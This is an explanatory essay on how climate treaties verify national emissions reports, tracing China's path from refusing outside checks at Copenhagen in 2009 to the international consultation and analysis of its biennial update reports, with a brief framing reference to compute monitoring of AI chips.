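# China and the international verification of its climate actions, from Copenhagen to the Paris rulebook, and what the record suggests about compute monitoring

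## How do climate treaties check what a country reports?

China emits more greenhouse gas than any other country, and governments have argued for years over who may check its figures. At the December 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, China refused to let outsiders verify its emission cuts. In 2018 it accepted reporting and review rules common to all countries, with allowances for developing ones, and it went through its first review under them in 2025 and 2026. This history is also relevant to compute monitoring, a newer proposal to check who holds advanced AI chips, where the chips are and what their holders do with them. There are few other cases of China first refusing outside checks and later agreeing to some.

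Countries negotiate climate agreements under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in 1992. Its member countries, or parties, meet every year, and a permanent secretariat handles their reports. Negotiators speak of measurement, reporting and verification, or MRV. Measurement means counting emissions or the effects of a policy. Reporting means publishing the result in an agreed form so that others can compare it. Verification means that someone checks it. A country can measure carefully and publish everything while refusing outside checks.

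### From coal to carbon dioxide

A greenhouse gas inventory is a country's official account, by sector, gas and year, of its emissions and removals (the gases that forests and soils take out of the air). Compilers estimate emissions from fuel by multiplying the quantity burned, usually taken from national energy statistics, by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas that a unit of the fuel gives off. They rarely measure emissions directly in chimneys. Garg, Kazunari and Pulles (2006), in *2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, the manual of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, advise that continuous measurement of flue gas generally costs too much to justify for carbon dioxide alone.

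Take 1,000 tonnes of a common type of coal, which the manual lists as "other bituminous coal". Its default values are 25.8 terajoules (TJ) of heat per 1,000 tonnes and 94,600 kilograms of carbon dioxide per terajoule:

25.8 TJ × 94,600 kg per TJ = 2,440,680 kg, or about 2,441 tonnes of carbon dioxide

Each tonne of coal yields about 2.44 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The gas weighs more than the coal because each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms as it burns.

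Suppose a country burns 1.1 billion tonnes of this coal but its statistical office records 1 billion. The inventory will show 2.44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 2.68 billion, a shortfall of about 244 million tonnes. Emissions are understated by the same 9 per cent as the coal, because no later step in the calculation corrects the error. Chemistry limits the error in carbon dioxide per terajoule, but not the error in tonnage. The manual's 95 per cent range for this coal's carbon dioxide per terajoule is about 5 per cent either side of the default. The heat in a tonne varies more, from 23 per cent below the default to 18 per cent above, so a country that burns a lot of coal does better to test its own than to rely on the default.

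Even honest statistics have a margin of error. Garg and colleagues recommend that compilers with no better information assume fossil fuel data are accurate to within 5 per cent. For a billion tonnes of coal, that is a possible error of 122 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in either direction.

The manual also offers a cross-check, the "reference approach", in which the compiler works from the fuel supply (production plus imports, minus exports and additions to stocks) rather than from who burned the fuel. A large difference between the two totals points to a mistake. But both totals draw on national statistics, and the international databases are only partly independent of these, because the International Energy Agency and the United Nations collect their energy data largely through questionnaires to national administrations. An examiner who works from documents can catch figures that contradict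 one another, but will probably miss a coal figure that is wrong by the same amount in every table. China's statisticians have revised old coal figures upward more than once.

### Five questions

Arrangements for checking a country's reported figures vary considerably. The following questions can be used to compare them, whether the figures concern coal, weapons or computer chips.

1. **Who measures?** In climate treaties the country's own agencies do.
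2. **Who examines the result?** It may be nobody, an auditor inside the country, a team of foreign experts or other governments.
3. **Where?** Examiners can read documents at a distance, visit the officials who wrote them, or enter a particular facility to check a declaration or a suspicion, which is on-site inspection.
4. **What may they ask?** A narrow mandate stops at whether the tables are complete. A wider one takes in methods and raw data, or even whether the country is doing enough.
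5. **What follows from a bad finding?** The country may receive advice, suffer embarrassment, or lose something it values.

### Two groups of countries

The 1992 convention checked countries' reports differently depending on whether they were listed in its Annex I. The list names the industrialised countries, including Russia and Ukraine, and all other parties, including China, are "non-Annex I". No formula determines which countries are on the list, and the Congressional Research Service's *Status of the Copenhagen Climate Change Negotiations* (2009), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that the climate texts do not define "developed" or "developing". China could therefore grow richer and emit more without its duties automatically changing.

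Article 12 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* sets out those duties. Every party must submit an inventory, "to the extent its capacities permit", and a general description of what it is doing about climate change. Annex I parties must add a detailed account of their policies and an estimate of how those policies will affect emissions. They had six months to send a first report, known as a national communication. Most other parties had three years from either the convention's entry into force for them or the date when funding for the work became available.

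The split rested on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Rich countries had put most of the extra greenhouse gas into the air, and they had the staff and money to report on it. By 2009, as the Congressional Research Service noted, non-Annex I countries produced most current emissions, while Annex I countries still accounted for most of the build-up since the Industrial Revolution. The old split still makes good sense if reporting is a burden that should follow responsibility for past emissions, but it leaves out China's emissions, which is a large gap if the aim is to know where emissions now come from.

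The two groups of countries differed more in how their reports were checked than in what they had to report. Expert teams reviewed the first national communications from Annex I countries between 1995 and 1997, according to UNFCCC (2000), and wrote reports of 25 to 27 pages, although the guidance had suggested ten. The UNFCCC's *Current review processes under the Convention and the secretariat's experience* (2012) describes the procedure in detail. The secretariat picks each team from a roster of experts nominated by governments and includes people from both groups, so experts from countries exempt from review help to review the others. The team studies the documents, normally visits the country, and drafts a report that the country can comment on before publication. The team makes technical judgments and may not judge a country's performance or level of effort politically.

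Inventories are checked more closely. Annex I countries submit one every year, with standard tables that go back to 1990 or another base year, and annual review became mandatory in 2003. The secretariat first checks that the submission is complete and in the right format. It then compares the data with other countries' figures, earlier years and international statistics, and flags anything unusual. An expert team raises these points with the country. Usually the experts meet in one place and review four or five countries together, which the secretariat calls a centralized review. At least once every five years, though, the team should visit the country. The visiting team normally has six members, with one specialist for each of the inventory's five sectors and a generalist.

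An in-country review lets the experts examine data, assumptions, documents and archives more closely and meet the people who compile the inventory. The procedure does not give them the right to enter a power station and weigh its coal.

The convention carries no sanctions, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added them. The protocol set binding emission limits for Annex I countries, and the United States never joined it. The experts who reviewed a country's reports could recommend an adjustment to a faulty estimate. If a country broke a mandatory reporting rule in a way that affected its commitments and did not resolve the problem, the experts had to list it as a "question of implementation" and refer it to a Compliance Committee. The committee's enforcement branch could suspend the country from emissions trading until it fixed the problem. By October 2012 the branch had considered questions about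 eight countries. The UNFCCC secretariat credited the reviews and the threat of suspension for the reliability of Annex I inventories.

The reviews depended on volunteer experts, and there were never enough of them. The number who took part in inventory reviews fell from 165 in 2010 to 126 in 2011. Desk reviews, in which experts work separately from their own offices, had already dropped out of use because they produced poor reports. Governments had also reduced the number of country visits. They used centralized review for most national communications in 2006 and 2007, and in the next round for those of countries that emitted less than 50 million tonnes a year. The 5 per cent margin on a billion tonnes of coal represents more than twice that amount in emissions, so dropping these visits reduced coverage only slightly.

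At the 2002 UNFCCC conference, the parties adopted guidelines for national communications from non-Annex I countries, including China, but the rules they adopted for technical review of inventories covered only Annex I countries. China's inventories were therefore not subject to that review. *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*, a set of slides by Gao, Ma and colleagues at institutes under China's environment ministry, lists China's first two national communications. The first, submitted in 2004, included an inventory for 1994, and the second, submitted in 2012, covered 2005. When the Copenhagen conference opened in 2009, the latest national inventory China had submitted to the United Nations was therefore the one for 1994, fifteen years earlier.

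That does not prove that China broke a rule, because the three-year deadline could run from when funding arrived, and the convention did not set how often later reports were due. Still, the Congressional Research Service named China as the notable case among countries that had resisted rules for regular reporting, which suggests that lack of capacity was only part of the reason. In 2009, Chinese agencies did the measuring and no foreign team examined the result, so three of the five questions (where, what and with what consequence) did not arise.

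### The Bali clause

Governments took up the imbalance in December 2007 at a conference on the Indonesian island of Bali. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–15 December 2007* (2007), they focused mainly on what should happen after 2012, when Kyoto's first set of limits would expire. Those limits bound neither the United States nor China. The conference produced the Bali Action Plan, which set the agenda for two years of talks that were to end in Copenhagen.

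The plan has parallel clauses on mitigation, the negotiators' word for cutting emissions. The clause on developed countries begins with "measurable, reportable and verifiable nationally appropriate mitigation commitments or actions". The clause on developing countries begins with their "nationally appropriate mitigation actions", then lists the technology, financing and capacity-building that should support those actions, and only then adds "in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner".

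That ending can be read grammatically in three ways. The phrase may apply to the actions, which would mean China's emission cuts must be open to verification. It may apply to the support, which would mean rich countries must prove they delivered the money and technology. Or it may apply to both.

Negotiators had fought over the word order. *Final hours of drama that led to the Bali decision*, an account by Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, reproduces an earlier draft that put "measurable and reportable" directly before developing countries' actions and did not include "verifiable". The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, found even this hard to accept. The talks then continued with two alternatives, one that kept that order and another that used all three words but moved them to the end, after the mention of support. The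 stricter word, "verifiable", therefore came in with the looser placement, perhaps because developing countries could more easily accept it if it might also bind donors.

On the last Saturday, the text before the full conference again put the demands on developing countries ahead of the aid. India objected that the document did not require industrialised countries to help with technology and funding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Climate talks stumble with deal in sight*. The newspaper reported that China objected to the procedure, because the organisers were trying to hold a vote while delegates from India and other developing countries were still outside the hall negotiating the wording. The American delegation insisted on emphasising developing countries' own efforts and, Inter Press Service reported, became isolated. The conference adopted the version with the three words at the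 end.

Countries kept arguing over what "measurable, reportable and verifiable" meant. According to Grassroots International's account of Bali, the Group of 77 and China emphasized using the three words to monitor rich countries' obligations on finance and technology. A negotiating note from UNFCCC (2009) includes wording that applies them to both developing countries' actions and developed countries' support, listing the two and adding "all of the above". The Congressional Research Service reported that by December 2009 most parties accepted that both needed checking. They had not settled whether to check support when a donor gave it, when a country received it, or by its effects.

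The clause left two larger gaps. It names no verifier, and proposals ranged from international expert panels, like those Annex I countries already faced, to independent bodies inside each country. Governments also had not agreed whether developing countries should report all their actions or only those that received foreign support. The choice makes little difference to a country that relies on aid for its climate policy, but it could determine whether outsiders had anything to verify in China, which had just announced a domestic target for 2020. Hultman reported from the conference, in *The Copenhagen Incarnation of Trust but Verify*, that China and India were already arguing that foreign monitoring of such targets would infringe their sovereignty.

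## What did China refuse at Copenhagen, and what did it accept?

China came to Copenhagen with a target for cutting its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide a country emits per unit of economic output. Lin and Buhi (2010), in *The Copenhagen Accord and the Silent Incorporation of the Polluter Pays Principle*, put the promised cut at 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. China also promised that by 2020 it would get about 15 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources and expand its forests by 40 million hectares.

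A country can cut its intensity while its emissions rise. Suppose the Chinese economy grew by 9 per cent a year from 2005 to 2020, roughly its pace at the time:

- Output in 2020: 1.09<sup>15</sup> = 3.64 times the 2005 level
- Emissions after a 40 per cent cut in intensity: 3.64 × 0.60 = 2.18 times the 2005 level
- Emissions after a 45 per cent cut: 3.64 × 0.55 = 2.00 times the 2005 level

China would keep its promise even while emitting about twice as much as before. The pledge still required some improvement, since emissions would rise 3.64-fold if intensity stayed constant. But anyone checking it would need two Chinese statistics, emissions and output, and an inflated output figure lowers the reported ratio of emissions to output just as unrecorded coal does.

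Premier Wen Jiabao told the conference that China had attached no conditions to its target and had not linked it to any other country's. Chinese officials took a similar position on verification. They offered rigorous internal accounting but ruled out any outside scrutiny, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enforcement of nations’ reduction promises is an obstacle at climate talks*.

### The BASIC countries

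Other countries shared this position. According to *When China said “no”*, by the Chinese journalist Cao, India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, went to Beijing in August 2009 to discuss an alliance against Western pressure. Ministers from Brazil, South Africa, India and China met in Beijing on 27 and 28 November, and the group took the name BASIC from their countries' initials. In *There Has Been A Shift*, Ramesh (2009) told the Indian Parliament that they had met to prepare for Copenhagen together.

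Todd Stern, the American special envoy for climate change, described the meeting less kindly in a talk at Chatham House, a London policy institute. Denmark, as the Copenhagen host, had been promoting a short agreement, politically but not legally binding, in which rich countries and large developing ones would all promise to act. Stern cited an Indian newspaper's anonymous source, who had attended the Beijing meeting, for the claim that it was meant to stop this plan. Both descriptions could be true, because a joint position against the Danish plan would serve both purposes.

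The Guardian published a leaked Danish draft on 8 December, the second day of the conference. Su Wei, a Chinese negotiator, said it was too early to discuss a year in which developing countries' emissions should peak. According to Lin and Buhi, he objected more strongly to passages on international verification of developing countries' actions. Many poorer governments had never seen the draft and were furious. China and India may have been less surprised, since an unnamed person close to the talks told the Los Angeles Times that both had helped write it. Stern said he did not know who had leaked the draft.

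On 16 December the four governments announced combined emission cuts of 2.1 billion tonnes by 2020 and insisted that these were voluntary and needed no outside verification. India had taken a similar position in October. In a leaked letter, Ramesh offered a report to the United Nations every two years but ruled out binding cuts, a peak year for emissions and international monitoring. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Great Betrayal at Copenhagen, India caves in to a bad deal* (2010) describes the letter and attacks Ramesh for later making concessions.

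Their interests differed, though. India emitted far less than China, both in total and per person. Ramesh told Parliament that the verification demand was really directed at China, which produced 23 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, and that no government had ever questioned India's data. India already published the carbon dioxide emissions of every power station in the country. On that evidence, it had less to fear from outside analysts than China did. Ramesh recalls in *Climate negotiations and India* that by the following year Brazil and South Africa wanted a legally binding agreement, which China and India opposed.

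### The reasons each side gave

China based its public case on sovereignty and history. Under the Kyoto Protocol, only rich countries had faced binding cuts and outside checks. Wen told the conference that developed countries had produced 80 per cent of emissions over the previous two centuries. Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate official, demanded that they make serious cuts.

Chinese officials also feared that agreed numbers would turn into a limit on growth. Apart from verification, the proposal they fought hardest was a global goal of halving emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. Cao reports the figures that Lü Xuedu, a Chinese delegate, used to explain the objection. The world emitted 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, so halving that would leave 10.5 billion tonnes for everyone. China alone had emitted 6 billion in 2005. With 9 per cent growth and the promised cut in intensity,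 its emissions would reach 12 to 13 billion tonnes by 2020, more than the whole world's allowance for 2050. A government that expected such growth had reason to be wary of international verification, which could become part of a system for enforcing a cap later.

In *How China Stiffed the World in Copenhagen*, Lee of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that Beijing refused international verification because it did not want foreigners to discover how unreliable its statistics were. Local officials won promotion by meeting centrally set targets and reported figures that met them, and the central government had limited means of checking those figures. Foreign experts would have found this out and reported that Beijing could not make its provinces carry out a climate policy. Lee had no inside source for what Wen was thinking, so the argument rests on what is known about Chinese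 statistics in general.

The Americans said they wanted transparency because developing countries would produce the great majority of future emissions. Stern pointed out that these countries already accepted scrutiny from the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization.

Stern also had to consider the Senate. In Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019), an interview about his years as envoy, he recalled why the United States had stayed out of Kyoto. A Senate resolution in the summer of 1997 had warned the government against any deal that harmed the economy or left out developing countries, and approving a treaty takes 67 of the 100 senators. Stern was determined not to accept another agreement that his country could not join. He therefore wanted one that was not legally binding in every part, and in which China's obligations did not look optional compared with America's.

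A climate bill was also before Congress. The House of Representatives had passed it by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, with a provision for tariffs on goods from countries that did not limit their emissions similarly, but the Senate had not yet voted. During the conference, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton wrote that transparency would make the agreement "operational, not just aspirational", a view that many senators shared. Verification would have given the administration more information about Chinese emissions and an answer to senators who thought China would cheat.

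### The $100 billion offer

On Thursday 17 December, with a day and a half of the conference left, Clinton announced that the United States would support a plan to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. She made the money conditional on transparency from China and the other large developing countries, and called a lack of transparency a "deal breaker".

The offer did little for China directly, since Stern had already said he did not envisage American public funds going there. Lee thought the offer was a trap, because if China kept refusing verification, poorer countries would lose the money and blame Beijing, which presented itself as their leader.

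China softened its position that day, three days after repeating that it would not accept international monitoring. He Yafei, the vice foreign minister, said that his government would consider voluntary "international exchanges" of information about its climate programmes. Stern later said that China never wants to be on the wrong side of poor countries, which supports Lee's reading. But the deadline was close and more than a hundred leaders were arriving, so China might have softened its position without the offer.

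### Wen's absence

After the Danish queen's dinner for the visiting leaders that night, the Danes invited some 25 to 35 of them to an 11 p.m. meeting in a last attempt to save the conference. It ran until about 3 a.m. and resumed at 8 a.m. Wen attended neither session, and He Yafei represented China.

Accounts conflict on why Wen was absent. American and European delegates took his absence as a snub, and Western newspapers reported that he was angry about verification. Stern, who was there, said that China had slowed everything down by sending a "bureaucrat" to a meeting of presidents and prime ministers. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that nobody had invited Wen to the Thursday meeting. Wen said in March 2010 that he had received no formal notice and had sent his foreign minister to protest. India's climate envoy, Shyam Saran, had raised the same complaint on the Friday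 afternoon of the summit.

It is plausible that Wen was not invited to a meeting put together over dinner. A missing invitation is a weaker explanation for his absence from the leaders' talks on Friday, which went on for hours when he was close enough to address the full conference. He might still have stayed away that day simply because he felt slighted.

In his speech Wen promised better domestic monitoring, more transparency and "international dialogue and cooperation", but he did not offer external verification. Barack Obama said in his speech that without accountability any agreement would be "empty words on a page". The two men then met privately for 55 minutes. A White House official said only that they had made progress.

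### The Friday evening meeting

By late afternoon the Americans wanted to see Wen again but could not find him. He and the other three BASIC leaders had gathered in another part of the building at about six o'clock. Ramesh, who was with them, writes that they immediately agreed nobody should be able to blame BASIC if the conference failed. About 15 minutes later Obama walked in unannounced with Clinton, Stern and several other officials.

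Ramesh and Stern disagree about what the meeting was for. Ramesh lists three subjects: a global goal for 2050, verification, and whether to seek a legally binding treaty. He also listed three in January 2010, starting with the 2050 goal, according to Down To Earth's *An interaction with Jairam Ramesh*. Stern remembers two: international review of developing countries' reports, and a commitment by countries to submit their pledges to the United Nations rather than only announce them at home. Verification is the only subject on both lists, and both men say it took a great deal of bargaining.

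Ramesh, He Yafei and the American negotiator Mike Froman had already tried several wordings that day without success. Ramesh and He Yafei had privately agreed to reject any text that did not mention respect for national sovereignty. When the leaders met, Obama sent the negotiators to a corner of the room to try again. The table follows the accounts Ramesh gave to Parliament and in his later article.

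| Wording | Proposed by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Scrutiny", "review", "verification" | United States | BASIC refused |
| "Dialogue", "discussion" | BASIC | United States refused |
| "Assessment" | United States | BASIC refused |
| "International consultations" | India | Obama feared a talking shop, then accepted when Ramesh cited the IMF and the WTO |
| "Technical analysis" | India, with Brazil adding "technical" | BASIC dropped "technical" after Obama said that it limited the scope |
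| Respect for "national sovereignty" | India and China | Obama accepted at once |

Stern had named the same two organisations the week before as examples of outside scrutiny. Ramesh used them to argue that consultations were harmless. He told Parliament that the IMF had consulted the Indian government every year for decades without eroding India's sovereignty.

If Ramesh remembers correctly, Wen accepted the compromise wording over the objections of his own chief climate official, Xie Zhenhua. Ramesh recalls that Xie banged the table and shouted, while Wen quietly told the interpreter not to translate.

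Stern credits Obama's intervention and remembers searching for wording with the Chinese, without mentioning India. Ramesh had some reason to exaggerate his own role in later years. But he first described the bargaining four days after it happened, to a hostile Parliament, when admitting that he had proposed concessions could only hurt him.

### Paragraph 5, before and after

A late draft of UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), printed in the *Indian Journal of International Law*, suggests that the remaining gap was narrow. Paragraph 5 of the draft already committed developing countries to report their actions and produce an inventory every two years. It also provided for domestic verification of those actions, and for international verification of actions with foreign support. A bracketed note between these provisions read "[Consideration to be inserted US and China]".

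The final UNFCCC text replaces the bracket with a single sentence, under which developing countries will report on how they are carrying out their actions, "with provisions for international consultations and analysis under clearly defined guidelines" that ensure respect for national sovereignty. In smaller changes to the paragraph, the drafters set 31 January 2010 as the date for submitting pledges, which fits Stern's memory of the second issue, and let the poorest countries and small islands act voluntarily and with support.

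The paragraph sets up two tracks, and the source of the money decides which one applies.

- **Actions with foreign support.** These go into a registry and undergo international measurement, reporting and verification, under guidelines that the UNFCCC conference adopts.
- **Actions a country pays for itself.** The country measures and verifies these at home and reports the result every two years. Other governments then get consultations and analysis.

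This division settled an argument left over from Bali about whether outsiders could check only the actions that rich countries paid for. China financed most of its own climate policy, so nearly all of that policy fell on the second track. Foreign funding had already brought outside checks under a Kyoto scheme that let rich countries buy credits from clean energy projects abroad. China had received credits worth more than $1 billion under the scheme. In December 2009 the United Nations body in charge suspended approvals for dozens of Chinese wind farms because it suspected that officials had lowered subsidies to make the farms eligible.

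The reporting duty was a considerable change for a country whose most recent emissions inventory covered 1994. The sentence on consultations is much vaguer. It does not specify who would do the analysis, where they would work or what would happen if they found a mistake. Dropping "technical" may have widened the range of questions the analysts could ask, but the mention of sovereignty gave China grounds to object to almost any of them. Governments left the details to guidelines they had yet to write.

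The two sides soon interpreted "consultations and analysis" in opposite ways. Stern said China had agreed to a form of international review. Ramesh told Parliament that the phrase did not mean review, scrutiny, verification or assessment. The Hindu reported that he admitted to a shift, since he had earlier promised only to inform the United Nations of what India was doing. He said the guidelines should not bring a stream of inspectors into the country, and that he could understand a refusal to hold consultations on nuclear power plants.

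Ramesh also argued that outside analysis could help a country with good scientists. A 1990 American report had put methane emissions from India's rice fields at 38 million tonnes a year. Indian researchers measured the emissions and found about 4 million tonnes, a figure that other countries, including the United States, came to accept.

Critics in both countries thought their own side had lost. Lee wrote that Obama had backed down. According to The Hindu, Arun Jaitley, a leader of the Indian opposition, warned that the wording would let rich countries claim in the next round that India had accepted international verification.

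*The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* (Bodansky 2010), a legal analysis, gives more weight to what BASIC conceded. Large developing countries agreed for the first time to list their pledges in an international document and to let others examine actions they had paid for themselves. Lin and Buhi stress that the Accord requires no international surveillance, an outcome China bargained hard for. The text supports both readings. China refused verification by foreigners but accepted that they could discuss and analyse its reports, something its officials had ruled out eight days earlier.

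The final text kept both the $100 billion and Clinton's condition. In paragraph 8, developed countries "commit" to the goal "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". The late draft has the same phrase about mitigation and transparency, but in it developed countries only "support" the goal.

### Who was to blame?

Within days, people were arguing over who had spoiled the conference. Mark Lynas, a British journalist who attended the leaders' talks as a member of the Maldives delegation, wrote in the Guardian that he had watched China wreck the talks. Ed Miliband, the British climate secretary, accused China of trying to "hijack" the agreement. Other Europeans spread the blame more widely. Sweden's environment minister, Andreas Carlgren, had said during the talks that he was waiting for both China and the United States to offer deeper cuts, and Gordon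 Brown, the British prime minister, hoped that both would show they were doing more.

Apart from the fight over verification, the critics' main evidence was the disappearance of the targets for 2050. The late draft included a halving of global emissions and a cut of at least 80 per cent by developed countries, but the final text includes neither. China opposed them, but it was not alone. Ramesh told Parliament that developing countries, "particularly India", had insisted on leaving out a numerical goal for global emissions. In The Hindu's *Hard Choices at Copenhagen*, he says that Saran argued against such a goal in front of Obama. China was more isolated in opposing a reference to limiting warming to 1.5 degrees, which small island states wanted. Stern says that China held out until nobody else in the room agreed with it, and then gave way.

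One Chinese reply, from Xinhua, answered the charge that Wen had boycotted the talks by complaining about the missing invitation. A broader one, from Cao, was that there would have been no strong agreement even if China had said yes. The House bill would have cut American emissions by 17 per cent from their 2005 level, which is about 4 per cent below 1990. The European Union was offering 20 to 30 per cent below 1990, and developing countries were asking for 40. The Senate might have rejected even the American figure, so in Cao's view a weak accord suited Washington too.

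China probably deserves much of the blame for the lack of 2050 targets. It is harder to argue that China wrecked the whole conference, because the United States could not have accepted the kind of binding treaty many delegates wanted, and because China made some concessions on verification in the final hours.

### An agreement the conference did not adopt

Obama and the BASIC leaders could not bind anyone else. The Danes put the Accord to the full conference at three o'clock on Saturday morning and gave delegates an hour to read it. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan attacked it, most of them because a small group had negotiated it behind closed doors. Most other governments, including many poor ones, wanted to adopt it, but the conference decides by consensus. At 10.35 the chair proposed that the conference merely "take note" of the Accord, and the delegates agreed, as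 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009) records.

China had not joined the attack on the Accord, but it did not defend it warmly. Its delegate doubted the legal significance of associating with a text that a "very small group" had negotiated, although the group had included China's premier. He also opposed an attempt to bring the Accord under the convention's rules on implementation.

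The Accord was therefore a political document with no legal force. Countries could associate themselves with it by writing to the secretariat. By 10 February 2010, more than ninety countries, with over 80 per cent of the world's emissions, had submitted their plans or asked to be associated. Bodansky notes that the four BASIC countries had not expressly associated themselves. According to Global Issues' *Copenhagen Accord Not Legal, Kyoto Protocol Is* (2010), their ministers had met in January and declared support for the Accord only as material for the official negotiations. The United States spent the year trying to have the Accord's wording expanded and formally adopted, and the next conference, at Cancún in Mexico, did both in December 2010.

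## What did "international consultation and analysis" involve in practice?

Governments turned the Copenhagen phrase "international consultations and analysis" into a procedure at conferences in Cancún (2010), Durban (2011) and Warsaw (2013).

### Three conferences

At Cancún, governments agreed that developing countries would send the secretariat a biennial update report every two years. Each report would contain a greenhouse gas inventory, describe what the country was doing to cut emissions, and list the foreign support it needed and had received. Technical experts would analyse the report, and other governments would then exchange views on it with the country. *COP 16 Cancun*, a briefing by the American think tank C2ES, describes this as a system to "help verify countries' actions". The governments promised only to make the actions and their effects more transparent.

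They also required the process to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty", and ruled out any discussion of whether a country's policies were appropriate. The experts could ask China how it had calculated the effect of closing a steel mill, but not whether it should close more.

The Durban decisions, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its seventeenth session* (2012), added dates and conditions. Developing countries "should" submit their first report by December 2014, "consistent with their capabilities and the level of support provided for reporting", and then one every two years. The inventory in each report could be no more than four years old. Only the poorest countries and small islands could report when they chose, so the timetable applied to China. In return, the decisions asked developed countries to cover the full agreed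 cost of preparing the reports.

At Durban, governments removed the Accord's distinction between actions with foreign funding and actions a country paid for itself by recognising that the guidelines for checking the two "correspond". A Chinese wind farm built with foreign aid would therefore face the same mild examination as one China had paid for.

The UNFCCC's *Composition, modalities and procedures of the team of technical experts*, the Warsaw decision, repeats the language about intrusion, punishment and sovereignty. Under it, the experts check which required items a report contains, analyse how clearly the country has explained them, and agree with the country on a list of the help it needs to report better. For inventories, they also check whether the methods match those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

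For China's reports, a team of experts from the secretariat's roster met for a week in Bonn, Germany, and sent written questions to Beijing through the secretariat. The experts then drafted a summary and gave it to China for comment. They answered and incorporated the comments, and finalised the text in consultation with China. The published summaries do not mark changes made at this stage, so a reader cannot tell whether China had a criticism softened or removed. The last step is a workshop, the "facilitative sharing of views", at which other governments can question the country about its report.

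### The stricter system for developed countries

At Durban, governments also set up "international assessment and review" for developed countries. Those countries had to submit their first reports by 1 January 2014, almost a year before developing countries, and for them the decision used the word "shall". The table compares the two systems on the five questions from the background section.

| Question | Developed countries | Developing countries, including China |
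|---|---|---|
| Who measures? | The country's own agencies | The country's own agencies |
| Who examines the result? | Foreign experts, then other governments | Foreign experts, then other governments |
| Where? | In the country or at a central location | At a distance |
| What may they ask? | Whether the data and methods are sound, and how far the country has got with its emission target | Whether the required information is there and is clear |
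| What follows from a bad finding? | Publicity, and for countries with Kyoto limits possible suspension from emissions trading | Publicity and a list of training needs |

Reviewers of developed countries worked under a similar ban on discussing whether policies were appropriate, so the ban was a smaller difference between the two systems than it might seem. Not every developed country faced penalties, either. The United States was outside the Kyoto Protocol and, like China, risked only embarrassment.

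China gained more from the lack of visits and from the timetable. Experts reviewed developed countries' inventories every year, and those countries had to report an unbroken series of annual figures. By the end of 2020, experts had analysed China's inventories twice, and China had published figures for five separate years.

The stated aims also differed. Governments wanted the reviews of developed countries to make their efforts comparable, and agreed on common tables for that purpose. The Durban guidelines for developing countries instead aimed to "respect the diversity of mitigation actions". Each of these countries could describe its policies in its own way, which made it harder to compare China's progress with other countries'.

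### Late reports and old data

*Technical analysis of the first biennial update report of China* (UNFCCC, 2018) and *Technical analysis of the second biennial update report of China* (UNFCCC, 2020) record how China fared.

| Step | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| China submits the report | 12 January 2017 | 25 June 2019 |
| Experts meet in Bonn | 22–26 May 2017 | 2–6 September 2019 |
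| Draft summary goes to China | 11 August 2017 | 2 December 2019 |
| China comments | 10 November 2017 | 27 February 2020 |
| Experts finalise the summary | 28 March 2018 | 17 June 2020 |
| Date on the published summary | 6 April 2018 | 14 July 2020 |

China submitted its first report more than two years after the deadline. If the two-year intervals ran from December 2014, three reports were due by December 2018, and China had submitted only one by then.

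China said its first report was late because it had to wait for funding. In 2015 the Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries, gave it $900,000 for the report, and China started work after that. This was a reasonable legal defence, because countries had agreed at Durban to tie the deadline to the support each one received. But it is hard to believe that China could not have found the money itself, since the same report described a new 20 billion yuan fund to help other developing countries deal with climate change.

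The second summary suggests a better explanation. It lists preparing inventories "on an institutionalized basis rather than on a project basis" among China's needs. China was apparently treating each inventory as a separate project that began when a grant arrived. That would explain the delays and the missing years between inventories, but the Chinese government could have changed this arrangement.

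The experts did not treat lateness consistently. The first report, with an inventory for 2012, arrived on 12 January 2017, just outside the four-year limit counting from the end of the inventory year. The team noted its publication date of December 2016 and recorded that China had met the rule. The second report, with an inventory for 2014, also had a December publication date but arrived nearly six months into the following year, and a different team recorded that China had not met the rule. China blamed a delay in funding and a 2018 reorganisation of its ministries.

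China took part in the workshop with other governments at the Katowice conference on 3 December 2018, nearly 23 months after submitting the report. The inventory under discussion was six years old. At the same conference, governments adopted the Paris rules that would replace this process.

### The first analysis

Six experts analysed the first report. They came from Antigua and Barbuda, Georgia, Greece, Malaysia, New Zealand and South Africa. Four of these are non-Annex I countries, as is China.

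China reported that it emitted greenhouse gases with the same warming effect as 11,896 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2012. Subtracting what forests and other land had absorbed left 11,320 million tonnes. China put the uncertainty at 5.4 per cent, or more than 600 million tonnes in either direction, but did not explain the assumptions behind that estimate.

The experts marked each required or encouraged item "yes", "partly" or "no". On China's inventory, they marked 21 items "yes", five "partly" and six "no", and two items did not apply. The items marked "no" included carbon monoxide and other gases that affect the climate indirectly, and a set of tables on forests and land. The experts marked "yes" for every item on China's climate policies and on the support it needed and received.

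Energy produced 78.5 per cent of the emissions, but the experts did not get enough data to repeat the calculation for that sector. China gave only totals for coal, oil and gas consumption, explaining that it had too much data to include and would provide more detail in a later report. It had cross-checked its total for fuel against the national fuel supply but did not report the gap between the two results. When the experts asked, China said the gap was below 5 per cent and therefore not worth reporting. Five per cent of the carbon dioxide from Chinese energy was about 430 million tonnes, ten times Hong Kong's total emissions that year.

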